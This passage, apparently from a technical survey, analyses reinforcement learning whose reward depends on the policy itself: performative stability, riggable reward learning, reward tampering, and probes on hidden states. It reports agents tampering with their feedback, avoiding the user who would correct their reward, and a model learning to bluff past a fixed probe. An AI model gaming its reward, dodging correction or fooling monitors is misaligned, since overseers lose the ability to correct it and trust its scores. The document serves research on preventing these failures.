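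A policy-gradient method without the second term may still raise its reward by changing the features. Its updates are not computed from the effect of θ on the features, but the features still change, and other parts of the training process may favour policies whose changes raise the reward.

### Stable policies and optimal policies

Let a policy consist of one number θ, with the reward

r = −(θ − φ)² + φ

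and suppose that the encoder, once trained on the policy's data, gives φ = 0.5θ + 1. For any fixed φ the best choice is θ = φ. Starting from θ = 0, the encoder settles at φ = 1, the policy retrains to θ = 1, the encoder moves to 1.5, and so on. Each round halves the distance to θ = 2, where φ is also 2 and the reward is 2.

A policy that anticipates the encoder's response maximises

−(0.5θ − 1)² + 0.5θ + 1

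instead. The maximum is at θ = 3, where φ = 2.5 and the reward is 2.25. The dropped term makes the difference. At θ = 2 the derivative with φ held fixed is 0, while the dropped term is 0.5. At θ = 3 the two are −1 and 1, and they cancel.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the terms for these two solutions. It studies predictions that influence what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the data that it produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is measured on the data that it produces. In the earlier example, θ = 2 is stable and θ = 3 is optimal.

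Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point if

ε < m/β

Here ε limits how far the data shift per unit of change in the model. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning it curves upward by at least m in every direction, and β limits how fast its gradient changes with the model or the data. If the model changes by a distance d, the data shift by at most εd, which changes the gradient by at most βεd. Because the loss curves by at least m, the new minimum lies at most βεd/m from the old one. Each round of retraining therefore moves the model less than the last when βε/m is below 1.

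In the example, m and β are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the distance to the stable point halves with each retraining. If the encoder instead responded with φ = 1.5θ + 1, retraining from θ = 0 would give 1, 2.5, 4.75 and ever larger values. This is the same reinforcing loop as before, in which the values grow without limit when the strength of the response exceeds 1.

The guarantee requires strong convexity as well as a weak response. Suppose a policy θ between −1 and 1 expresses a preference between two rooms, left and right. The reward is −φθ, where the feature φ = εθ records which room the agent has recently favoured and ε > 0. If φ is even slightly positive, the best policy is −1. That policy makes φ negative, so the best policy becomes 1. Retraining alternates between these extremes forever, however small ε is. Perdomo and colleagues use an example of this form to show that the guarantee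 can fail without strong convexity, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, confirms that retraining has no general guarantee if any one of the three conditions fails. This matters for reinforcement learning because the expected reward for a single decision is linear in the action probabilities, so it has no curvature unless the developer adds some.

#### Performative reinforcement learning

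*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) applies these ideas to environments whose rewards and transitions depend on the policy. Its example of the difference between the two solutions has one state and two actions. If the policy chooses action A with probability p, A earns ½ − εp and B earns ½ + εp. Always choosing B is stable and earns ½ per step. Choosing A a quarter of the time is optimal and earns ½ + ε/8. With ε = 0.2 that is 0.525 per step, or a discounted total of 52.5 at γ = 0.99, compared with 50 for the stable policy. The optimal policy is not stable, because at p = ¼ action B earns 0.55 and A only 0.45. A learner that treats these rewards as fixed will switch to B, and B's advantage then disappears.

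Mandal and colleagues supply the missing curvature with a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of squared discounted visit counts, which favours policies that spread their visits evenly. Retraining converges if

λ > 12S^(3/2)(2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴

where S is the number of states and ε_r and ε_p measure how strongly the rewards and transitions respond to the visit counts. Even if only the rewards respond, with ε_r = 0.01, 100 states and γ = 0.9, λ must exceed 2.4 million. Rewards between 0 and 1 give a return of at most 10 here, while a policy that spreads its visits perfectly evenly over two actions per state would pay a penalty of 600,000. The guarantee holds, but it describes a policy that almost ignores the reward. A worst-case bound may greatly overstate the penalty that a given system needs, and the researchers' grid-world experiments examine how convergence depends on its size.

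Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends the convergence result from the tabular case to linear function approximation. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) lets the environment depend on its own past as well as on the current policy. This is closer to how an encoder changes, since it carries over most of its weights from one update to the next.

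#### Which solution should a designer want?

In performative prediction the goal is the optimum, because the loss measures real outcomes. Stable points can be good substitutes for it, since Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable point lies within 2Lε/m of every optimum, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. In the first example, L is at most 3 over the relevant range, so the bound is 1.5, and the actual distance is 1.

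*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that retraining can converge to a stable point that is the worst choice available. For example, the reward could be −θ² + 2φθ, with the encoder responding to policy θ by setting φ = 0.75θ. The best policy for a fixed φ is θ = φ, so each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, and θ converges to 0, where the reward is 0. Any other θ would earn a positive reward, 0.5θ², after the encoder responds.

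*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms find stable policies rather than optimal ones, and looks for a policy that reaches the optimum. With a co-trained reward, a designer may want to avoid the optimum. Moving from θ = 2 to θ = 3 in the first example lowers the reward from 2 to 1 if φ stays at 2. The change in φ then adds 1.25. If φ records a real improvement, such as a skill that makes later success possible, the initial loss is worthwhile. If φ is only an artefact of the encoder, the policy scores higher even though its behaviour is one point worse.

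### How a policy can steer without the missing term

Retraining in the first example does not account for how the encoder will respond, but that response still raises the reward. Between θ = 0 and θ = 2, the reward rises from 0 to 2. One point comes from the policy matching the features more closely, and the other from the increase in φ. The features drift here even though the policy has no incentive to change them, and the drift could equally have lowered the reward, as the shared weight did at w = −1. A rising φ is therefore weak evidence that training favours steering.

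#### Selection between runs

Developers often train several policies and keep the one with the highest reward, and that reward includes any gain from changed features. Suppose three imperfect runs of the example end at θ = 1.8, 2 and 2.6. After the encoder responds, they earn 1.89, 2 and 2.21. The developers would keep the policy at 2.6, even though it matches its own features worst and no gradient pointed toward it.

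*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this kind of selection. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's data that the learner causes. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if causing the shift would improve performance, and "revealed" if a given training method would learn to exploit it with enough capacity and experience. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden, so whether it is hidden depends on the training method.

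One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −0.5. The discount factor is zero, which should make the agent ignore the next reward and defect. Agents trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, almost always defected.

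The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents in large populations then often cooperated, even though each agent's own learning rule still had a discount factor of zero. The result was similar in a supervised prediction test, where a deliberately bad prediction of one quantity made the other perfectly predictable on the next step.

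Selection over longer periods is only part of the explanation, because some agents cooperated even when selection happened after every step. An agent that cooperates now has probably cooperated just before, so cooperation tends to coincide with high rewards. Q-learning can mistake this correlation for an effect of cooperating, even without any selection. With a discount factor of zero, it mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, and longer runs of 50,000 steps showed the same behaviour. However, these runs needed a specially chosen starting memory and state, and the agent always learned to defect without them.

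Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news service in which recommendations change readers' interests and their loyalty to the service. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed the readership faster and readers' interests more. The additional shift appeared only above 60% accuracy, perhaps because weaker learners could not exploit the incentive. Because the simulation was designed so that recommendations shift the readership, the result shows that selection among learners can amplify such a shift, but it does not measure the size of the effect in a real service.

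The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefits the next. In the simple tests, it brought behaviour close to the level without selection, except in some small populations, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the news simulation, it had no clear effect on the shift. The copies diverged there, and the best recommendations may have differed between them. For a co-trained reward, a simpler precaution is to select runs and hyperparameters by a fixed measure.

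#### Returns that span a change in the features

If the encoder changes within the period over which the agent adds up rewards, the ordinary policy gradient already reinforces actions that raise later rewards by changing the encoder. The encoder's weights are then part of the environment's state, which the agent's actions can affect. Suppose an action lowers the current reward by 1 and raises every later reward by 0.05 through the encoder. The discounted later gains total 0.05γ/(1 − γ), which is 0.45 at γ = 0.9 and 4.95 at γ = 0.99. The action increases the total discounted reward when γ exceeds about 0.952.

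*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same structure with a person's changing preferences in place of network weights. In one example, a recommender can turn a user into a conspiracy theorist. The first such recommendation gets a reward of −100, but the changed user rates each later one at 100, so by the third step the influence has raised the total reward. The paper proves for a simple class of environments that if the average reward after the influence is higher than any average without it, every optimal policy uses the influence once the horizon is long enough.

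A short horizon does not remove every incentive for unwanted influence. Clickbait raises engagement immediately but reduces trust later, so a recommender that looks one step ahead chooses it, while one that looks further may not. Scoring everything by the user's initial preferences fails in other cases. A user who wants to become a poet may come to hate being one, but a system that optimises the original wish would keep encouraging the user to write. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each either permits unwanted influence or risks being too cautious to be useful. Some of the difficulty is specific to people, because their later preferences may legitimately deserve weight, whereas an encoder's later scores do so only if the encoder has become more accurate.

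### Learning a reward that the policy cannot rig

A system that learns its reward while acting on it must let experience change the reward, but it can still limit which changes the policy is able to choose. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, formalise this limit. In their model, a learning process assigns probabilities to possible reward functions, given everything that happened in an episode. It is riggable if the policy can change the expected reward function, the average of the possible functions weighted by their probabilities. It is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on the environment, so that the agent's experience is merely evidence about it:

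P(R | history) = Σ P(R | environment) P(environment | history)

where the sum runs over possible environments.

Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as the reward function. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If the mother is certain to say banker and the father doctor, the process is riggable, because the child can determine the answer by choosing which parent to ask.

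An uninfluenceable process can't be riggable, but an unriggable one may still be open to manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the reward functions for white winning and black winning without changing which side it will play. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the expected reward function is unchanged. But the agent is now rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

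Worse, a riggable process can make an agent sacrifice reward with certainty, by choosing an action that gives less reward under all of its reward functions. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1, and banking gives 10 while medicine gives 1. The child still asks her and gets 9, although asking the father would give 1 more under either reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process leads to such a sacrifice after some relabelling of its reward functions, and that unriggable processes never do.

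An experiment tested the theory with Q-learning in a grid world where money earns 10 for a banker, a stethoscope earns 1 for a doctor, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that has asked nobody receives the average of the two rewards. The mother's answer counts as correct. A second agent, called counterfactual, uses the answer she would have given if it had followed a fixed default policy of walking to her.

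| Parents' answers | Standard agent's measured reward | Standard agent's correct reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother to ask a question whose answer is already certain, because its reward changes only when it asks. In the second, it avoids both parents and takes the money, since either parent's answer would leave it with the harder career. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer.

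These results show that dropping the feature-change term is not enough to prevent steering. Q-learning has no gradient through the reward, yet it found policies that controlled what the reward became, because the reward changed within an episode and the agent could observe the current state of the reward learning. An agent has much less opportunity to do this when the encoder changes only between episodes and the agent cannot observe its weights. The second case resembles the earlier one of an agent that never opens a drawer, because both agents avoid the evidence that would correct the reward.

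The idea behind the counterfactual agent could be applied here by training the encoder on data from a fixed reference policy. The policy being trained could then no longer change the features through the data it collects, but the encoder may be inaccurate in states that only a better policy reaches. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a similar drawback. A process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers must settle a great deal in advance to make one that is uninfluenceable. At the other extreme, when a reward depends on a majority vote among a model's own answers, the policy supplies all of the evidence.

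### Removing the incentive to tamper with the reward

A policy may be able to change its reward without the agent having a reason to do so. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) study when an agent has such a reason. They distinguish changing the reward function from corrupting its input, for example by putting a picture in front of a camera. They then draw a diagram of what can influence what. If no path leads from an action through the reward function to the reward that the agent is maximising, the agent cannot increase that reward by tampering with the function. If there is such a path, tampering might increase the reward but won't necessarily do so.

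In one grid world, the agent should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its initial reward function rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. Visiting the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for each object type between −1 and 1. An ordinary optimal agent sets both rewards to 1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

One solution is for the agent to judge all future outcomes by its current reward function. The result depends on how the agent predicts its own later actions. If it expects to follow whatever reward function it has at the time, it has a reason to keep the function from changing, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it plans as though the current function will govern all its later actions, it has no reason to prevent or cause a change. It then does not avoid the user, the correction takes effect, and it gathers diamonds.

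Relabelling a replay buffer with the newest reward approximates the version that ignores future changes, because the critic is trained on stored transitions that are all scored by the same reward function. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may ignore future changes by default, while some versions of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may take them into account. The relabelling recommended for accuracy in earlier sections may therefore also weaken the policy's incentive to steer the features.

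The conclusion that a policy has no incentive to change the features rests on two assumptions. The reward function must not affect the environment except through the agent's actions, and the reward must depend on the state of the environment, not on the reward function's later parameters. The first assumption fails if people see the scores and react to them. An information-gain bonus violates the second because it rewards changes in the agent's own model. Ignoring future changes to the reward function would also defeat the purpose of many exploration bonuses. An agent that expects a novelty bonus of 1 every time it returns to a room will plan to keep returning, even though the bonus will soon fade. SOFE lets the agent anticipate that the bonus will fade.

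Everitt and colleagues also consider rewards computed from an agent's internal beliefs, which makes it harder to earn reward by corrupting an observation. But the encoding of those beliefs can change in training, and a fixed reward head may then reward the opposite behaviour, as in the rotation example. An agent that anticipates this may have a reason to prevent its model from changing, or to change the head along with it. An agent that plans with its current model has no such reason, but its encoding can still change and reverse its reward.

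#### Evidence from trained agents

The arguments about reward tampering use diagrams and small examples worked out by hand. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trained neural-network policies in *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a simulated 3D world in which agents can corrupt their own feedback. Standard algorithms learned to tamper. The alternative, decoupled approval, draws two actions independently from the policy at each step. The agent carries out one, receives a score for the other, and learns only from the scored action.

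Suppose honest work deserves a score of 1 and tampering a score of 0, but carrying out the tampering action adds 10 to whatever score comes next. A standard agent receives 10 for tampering and 1 for work. With decoupling, the extra 10 is equally likely to accompany either scored action, so on average work still scores 1 more. In general, if c is the amount added and k is the scored action, the corruption contributes

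E[c] E[∇log π_θ(k|s)] = 0

to the policy gradient. The expectation splits into two factors because the actions are independent, and the second factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions always sum to one.

The decoupled agents avoided tampering and still performed the task well. Without a correction for how often the agent asks about each action, the Q-learning version can converge to tampering. The supervisor must also account for an action's long-term consequences when scoring it, because the agent maximises only the immediate score. An ordinary reward doesn't require this of the supervisor.

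The proof also assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the score of every action in a given state. An encoder update that raised all scores by 10 would meet this condition, but one that rotated the features would not. If taking an action changes the encoder so that the action later scores higher than its alternatives, the independent draw no longer removes that advantage.

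## What happens when a language model's reward is read from hidden states?

The hidden states of a language model are the vectors that it computes for each token, layer by layer, before it predicts the next one. They can contain information that the model does not express in its answers, such as how doubtful a claim is. To extract it, a developer collects labelled texts, records their hidden states at one layer and trains a probe on them. A linear probe computes

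score = w·φ(text) + b

where φ(text) is a hidden state, often averaged over several tokens, and the weights w and b come from training. If the score predicts a property that the developer wants, it can serve as a reward.

The developer must then choose which model the probe reads. Using hidden states from the model in training requires no extra computation, but every policy update may change the reward for the same response. With a frozen copy, the reward depends only on the text, but the system has to pass each finished response through the copy.

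### A reward model that reads the policy's current states

Huang and colleagues chose the model in training for R2M, the reward model described earlier that blends the policy's hidden states into its own representation of a response. The system updates R2M's attention module and scoring head in three steps:

1. It scores the latest responses again, using hidden states from the updated policy.
2. For each query, it labels the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected.
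3. It trains the two parts to widen the gap between these scores, with the loss −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected).

The preference labels come from the reward model's own scores. If R2M ranks a poor response highest, the loss reinforces the mistaken ranking.

A second loss, which makes up 30% of the total, is meant to spread out scores that have become nearly identical. However, it first standardises the scores within each group of responses, so doubling every gap between scores doesn't change the loss. The loss is lower when one response's score stands out from the rest of its group than when the scores split into two equal halves.

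The table gives win rates, in per cent, for a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarises Reddit posts and an 8-billion-parameter chat model. Both were trained with GRPO, a critic-free algorithm of the kind described earlier.

| Reward model | Summarisation | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 42.3 | 22.6 |
| Frozen, without policy states | 75.2 | 32.6 |
| Frozen after further training on preference data | 66.3 | 34.3 |
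| Head updated, without policy states | 67.0 | 33.9 |
| Policy states, no updates to R2M | 51.1 | 27.0 |
| Policy states, module and head updated | 81.0 | 39.4 |

The fall from 75.2 to 51.1 occurred in a version whose attention module had never learned to read hidden states, so the module's output would have meant little even if the states had stayed the same. The drop therefore doesn't measure how much drifting features harm a fixed head. Measuring that would require training the module first and then freezing it while the policy kept changing.

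Huang and colleagues also replaced the hidden states with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. In dialogue training with RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO, the win rate was 26.4% with noise, 27.4% with real states but no reward model updates, and 38.2% with the full method. A frozen reward model without policy states reached 30.2%. Hidden states are useful once the reward model has been trained to use them, but these results do not show that the states must come from the current policy. Testing a version that uses states from a frozen copy of the starting policy would show how much the current states add.

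The theory behind R2M does not settle this either. It bounds the reward model's error by a sum of two terms. Using hidden states reduces one term but not the other, which grows as the policy's responses shift.

Training the reward model on its own labels did not reliably help it. When Huang and colleagues updated the head without giving it the policy's states, the dialogue win rate rose slightly but the summarisation win rate fell by 8 points. When they included the states, the reward model improved. Its accuracy on held-out preference pairs was 72.3% before they added the new module, 68.3% or 69.2% with the module untrained, depending on the policy, and 77.4% or 78.6% after training. The labels of these pairs do not depend on R2M's scores, so the gain cannot come only from the model agreeing with its own labels.

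R2M also gave higher rewards than the frozen model throughout training, but Huang and colleagues suspect that the second loss inflated the scores. The win rates are better evidence since R2M does not compute them. The chat model's responses were also about 8% shorter than with RLOO and a frozen reward model, so longer responses do not explain its wins. However, R2M still reads the policy's own states, so reward steering through shared weights remains possible.

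### Probes on a frozen copy

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, kept the policy's changing states out of the reward. Their method, RLFR, trains a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to correct its own hallucinations, which are false statements that it presents as fact. It works as follows:

1. One probe finds the checkable claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false.
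2. When the second probe raises an alarm, the policy decides, in a separate context, whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a suitable passage.
3. A frozen copy of the original model reads the passage. One probe on its hidden states scores retractions and another scores corrections.
4. The reward is the probe's score multiplied by the frozen model's ratings of how readable and relevant the passage is.

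Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, supplied the labels for training the probes. Using it to compute every reward in the first 300 steps would have cost about $344,000, while the probes cost about $3,800. With 256 candidate corrections for each claim, the probes' choices were right nearly 15 percentage points more often than the choices Gemma made by rating its own corrections.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. This figure includes several changes:

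| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The policy makes fewer false claims unaided | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into the answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve the claims they address | 13 |

The system reached 58% by sampling 32 candidate passages for each suspect claim and using the reward probes to choose among them. Without the monitoring probes, the trained policy kept only the 10-point gain. Adding the monitor and inserted corrections to the original model, without reinforcement learning, gave a reduction of roughly 31%. The trained policy made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so its gain did not come from saying less.

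Prasad and colleagues then selected passages by running the reward probes on the trained policy's own hidden states. The success rates were essentially the same as with the frozen copy, so any drift had hardly affected which passages were selected. The copy may still have been needed during training. It prevented the policy from earning reward by changing its own hidden states, which the policy might have learned to do if the reward had been computed from them.

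#### What freezing leaves open

Because the copy and the probes are both fixed, the policy cannot change the score of a given text, which closes all three routes to the features. It can still learn to produce texts that the probes overrate, as with any frozen reward model. Prasad and colleagues found that it was easier for the policy to learn to correct claims than to evade the probes, but they caution that further optimisation could reverse this. Their evaluation used the same grading system that had labelled the probes' training data, so a grader's mistake could count as a success in both training and evaluation. They checked the grader's judgements by hand to limit this problem.

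A fixed probe can also lead a policy to produce too little variety. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained one language model, the generator, to write exercises for another, the solver. In mathematics and coding, an exercise counts as useful if the solver succeeds in one to three of eight attempts. In software engineering, a single attempt can take tens of minutes, so their method, PROPEL, uses a probe to predict usefulness from the hidden states of a frozen model. The generator's reward is the probe's score for a valid exercise and a fixed penalty for an invalid one.

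PROPEL roughly doubled the share of useful coding puzzles, from 10.1% to 20.0% for a 3-billion-parameter solver and from 5.3% to 12.6% for a 7-billion-parameter one. In mathematics, the share rose about 1.7-fold. When the generator had to plant bugs in unfamiliar software projects, the share of useful bugs rose from 9.8% to 19.6%, although this comes from one training run. The bugs also became much harder, with the solver failing every attempt on 61% of them, up from 18%.

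The selected probes were weak classifiers, with a balanced accuracy of 59% to 66%, where guessing gives 50%. Even so, they worked better as a reward than the solver's actual results, which raised the share of useful puzzles to only 14.0%. Rewarding the generator with actual results used 53,664 solver attempts during training, while the probe needed 22,592 before training. The probe may have worked better because it gives each puzzle a graded score, whereas the actual result is only useful or not useful.

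The cost was variety. With the 3-billion-parameter solver, puzzles about sorting came to dominate:

| Reward | Useful puzzles | Share of the most common topic |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 10.1% | 32% |
| One probe | 20.0% | 74% |
| Lower score of two probes | 17.3% | 69% |
| Original probe and a probe trained on its mistakes | 15.3% | 32% |

Even a perfect probe could cause this loss of variety, because it scores each puzzle separately. If one kind of puzzle is reliably useful, the generator gets no extra reward for writing other kinds. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model preserved more variety but reduced the share of useful puzzles.

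Taking the lower score of two probes helped only slightly with this solver. For the last row, Wolf and colleagues collected puzzles that the first probe had rated highly but that were too easy or too hard for the solver. They trained a second probe to reject these puzzles and those on the overused topic, then rewarded the generator in its next run with the lower of the two scores. Variety returned almost to its original level. This result comes from one run, while the other rows are averages over three.

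The second probe failed when used alone. The generator avoided the old topic but turned to very easy text-manipulation puzzles, and only 1.8% of its output was useful. Together, the two probes form a reward that changes between runs, but the hidden states they read stay fixed. The new labels also come from the solver's results, while R2M takes its labels from its own scores.

The frozen model can be a separate model that shares no weights with the policy, rather than an earlier version of it. Wolf and colleagues kept the original probe on a Qwen model and trained a Mistral model as the generator. The share of the Mistral model's puzzles that were useful rose from 5.2% to 9.6%.

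### Exploration bonuses from hidden states

Hidden states can also measure how much a response differs from others. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, use them to encourage a model to try different solutions to a problem. For each problem the policy writes eight responses. The system averages the last-layer hidden states of each response into a vector h and computes

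bonus = hᵀM⁻¹h, with M = λI + h₁h₁ᵀ + … + h₈h₈ᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and λ a positive constant. The bonus is small for a response that resembles many others. For example, take λ = 1 and just three responses, with features (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The matrix M then has 3 and 2 on its diagonal, so each of the two identical responses gets a bonus of 1/3 and the other gets 1/2. (The actual method first subtracts the average of the group.) The system adds a small multiple of the bonus to the reward for a correct answer, and gives no bonus when all eight answers are wrong.

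According to the details on compute use, h comes from the frozen base model, although the notation in the main description suggests that it comes from the policy in training. The extra pass through the base model makes each training step take about 1.37 times as long. Reading h from the current policy would avoid this slowdown.

Some kinds of drift would not affect this bonus. If all features rotated together, M would rotate with them and every bonus would stay the same, unlike the score of a fixed linear probe. But the bonuses would change if the features grew in magnitude. With λ = 1, two responses with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) each get a bonus of 0.5. If the policy doubled its features, each would get 0.8 for the same text. GRPO would subtract this shared increase, but it would not remove an increase that was larger for some responses than for others.

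The system compresses the hidden states with a new random projection at every step, so the bonus for the same eight responses can vary even when the model is frozen. This variation has no consistent direction that a policy could exploit for long.

The bonus helped most when the model had many attempts at each problem. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, Tuyls and colleagues found that 80 attempts by a model trained with the bonus were as likely to include a correct answer as 256 attempts by a model trained with plain GRPO. With large numbers of attempts, the model trained with plain GRPO did worse than it had before training, and the bonus prevented this. The comparison does not separate the benefit of frozen states from that of the bonus.

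The case for freezing is stronger when the matrix covers all of training. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method, DEPO, for models that learn from comparisons of two responses. DEPO represents each comparison by the difference between the two responses' features and favours comparisons unlike those already collected. It takes these features from a frozen policy network and uses the same projection throughout training.

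Suppose λ = 1 and the system has collected 99 comparisons with the feature difference (1, 0). The matrix then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, and the bonus for another such comparison is proportional to √(1/100) = 0.1. If the encoder later rotated its features by 90 degrees, the same comparison would become (0, 1) and its bonus would be ten times as large. The old entries in the matrix would describe directions whose meaning had changed. DEPO's theoretical guarantee assumes a known, fixed feature map.

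### How far hidden states move

Reading the reward from the current model's hidden states would be less risky if those states barely changed during training. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured the change in four families of models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In each family, Tsatsos trained a probe to recognise harmful requests from the base model's hidden states, then applied it unchanged to two other versions of the model. One was distilled, or fine-tuned on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, and the other was tuned to follow instructions. A preliminary run also included models trained by reinforcement learning alone.

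The table shows how far the direction from the average safe request to the average unsafe request rotated. AUC is the probability that the probe gives a random unsafe request a higher score than a random safe one. On the base models, AUC ranged from 0.878 to 0.931.

| Training after the base model | Rotation | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 30.5° to 35.1° | −0.011 to +0.010 |
| Instruction tuning | 17.1° to 33.6° | −0.006 to +0.027 |
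| Reinforcement learning alone | At most 2.6° | At most 0.002 either way |

A rotation of this size does not necessarily do much harm. If the two classes formed round clouds of equal size and the probe pointed straight from one centre to the other, a rotation by θ would multiply the separation by cos θ, leaving 82% at 35 degrees. On the distilled models, the old probes kept between 88% and 98% of a newly trained probe's separation, probably because part of the rotation lay in directions that don't affect the probes' output. Retraining the probes on the distilled models raised the AUC by only 0.006 to 0.033.

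The scores were less stable than their ranking. At the default cutoff, the base-model probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and 38% to 68% when applied to the distilled models. A reward with a fixed cutoff could therefore be given much more or less often even when AUC changes only slightly.

The result for reinforcement learning is the weakest. For individual requests, the hidden states before and after training had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998. Since these models had barely changed, Tsatsos warns that they provide no evidence about reinforcement learning in general. The records of the reinforcement learning run are also less complete. The probes read requests written by others, whereas a reward is usually computed from the policy's own responses.

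Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) found in *Honesty Is a Race* that reinforcement learning can move hidden states enough to mislead a fixed probe. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The model earned one reward for answering "derivable", even without a valid proof, and a different reward for answering "underivable" and listing everything that does follow. When the first reward was relatively high, the model often learned to bluff by answering "derivable" whether or not the statement followed.

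Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to distinguish derivable from underivable problems. They applied it unchanged to ten models that had learned to bluff on the simpler of two versions of the task. The probe still ranked the problems well, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99, but at its original cutoff it misclassified 55% to 98% of the underivable problems as derivable. In models that ended training honest, its accuracy was 91% to 99.6%.

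The bluffing models' hidden states thus still distinguished the two kinds of problem, but the probe's scores for underivable problems had moved past the cutoff. Changing only the cutoff would restore much of the probe's accuracy. If the scores in each class were normally distributed with the same spread, an AUC of 0.92 would allow about 84% accuracy and an AUC of 0.99 about 95%.

Bottman and Oblomkov used the probe only for measurement, so training did not reward the model for changing its probe scores. Suppose a developer had instead rewarded the model whenever its answer agreed with the probe. If the probe had read the bluffing model's current hidden states and kept the old cutoff, it would have approved false answers to most underivable problems. Its classification of each problem would have stayed the same if it had read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the starting model.

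## What happens when a model's own outputs set its reward?

The reward model R2M reads the policy's hidden states, but its attention module and scoring head have weights of their own. Other methods have no separate reward weights and compute the reward from the probabilities that a language model assigns to its own words, or from the agreement among its answers, so every policy update also changes the reward. Developers can use these methods without knowing the correct answers. They often work well for tens or hundreds of updates, but accuracy usually collapses in longer runs on large sets of problems.

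### Rewards from certainty and agreement

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which rewards a response for how certain the model was while writing it. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary V. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from a uniform distribution U and averages the result over the response:

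u(o) = (1/|o|) Σ KL(U ‖ p_θ(· | q, o_<i)) = −(1/(|o||V|)) Σ Σ log(|V| p_θ(j | q, o_<i))

Here q is the question, o is the response, |o| is its length, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The sums run over the positions i in the response and the tokens j in the vocabulary. With a two-token vocabulary, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0, 0.9 and 0.1 would score 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 would score 1.61. The score rises without limit as the unlikely tokens become less likely.

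A majority-vote reward uses only the final answers. The system samples several responses to a question, finds the most common answer and computes

r(y) = 1 if the answer in y is the most common one, and 0 otherwise

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained models on this reward alone. Neither formula contains the correct answer, so both rewards rely on the observation that language models tend to be more certain and more consistent when they are right.

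Both methods treat the reward as a constant when they update the policy, so the update cannot raise the reward by following its gradient. Zhao and colleagues compared this approach with optimising self-certainty directly as a loss. With the direct loss, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, while the policy-gradient version stayed stable. In both methods, updates can still change the reward because the policy and the reward share weights, although Intuitor uses GRPO, which cancels out any increase in certainty shared by all responses to a question.

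### How a vote strengthens the leading answer

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives answer A with probability 0.6. In a vote among three samples, A wins with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

If the model gives answer A with probability 0.4, A wins a majority vote of three samples with probability 0.352. Larger votes further increase the more likely answer's advantage. With 32 samples, an answer with probability 0.6 wins with probability of about 0.87.

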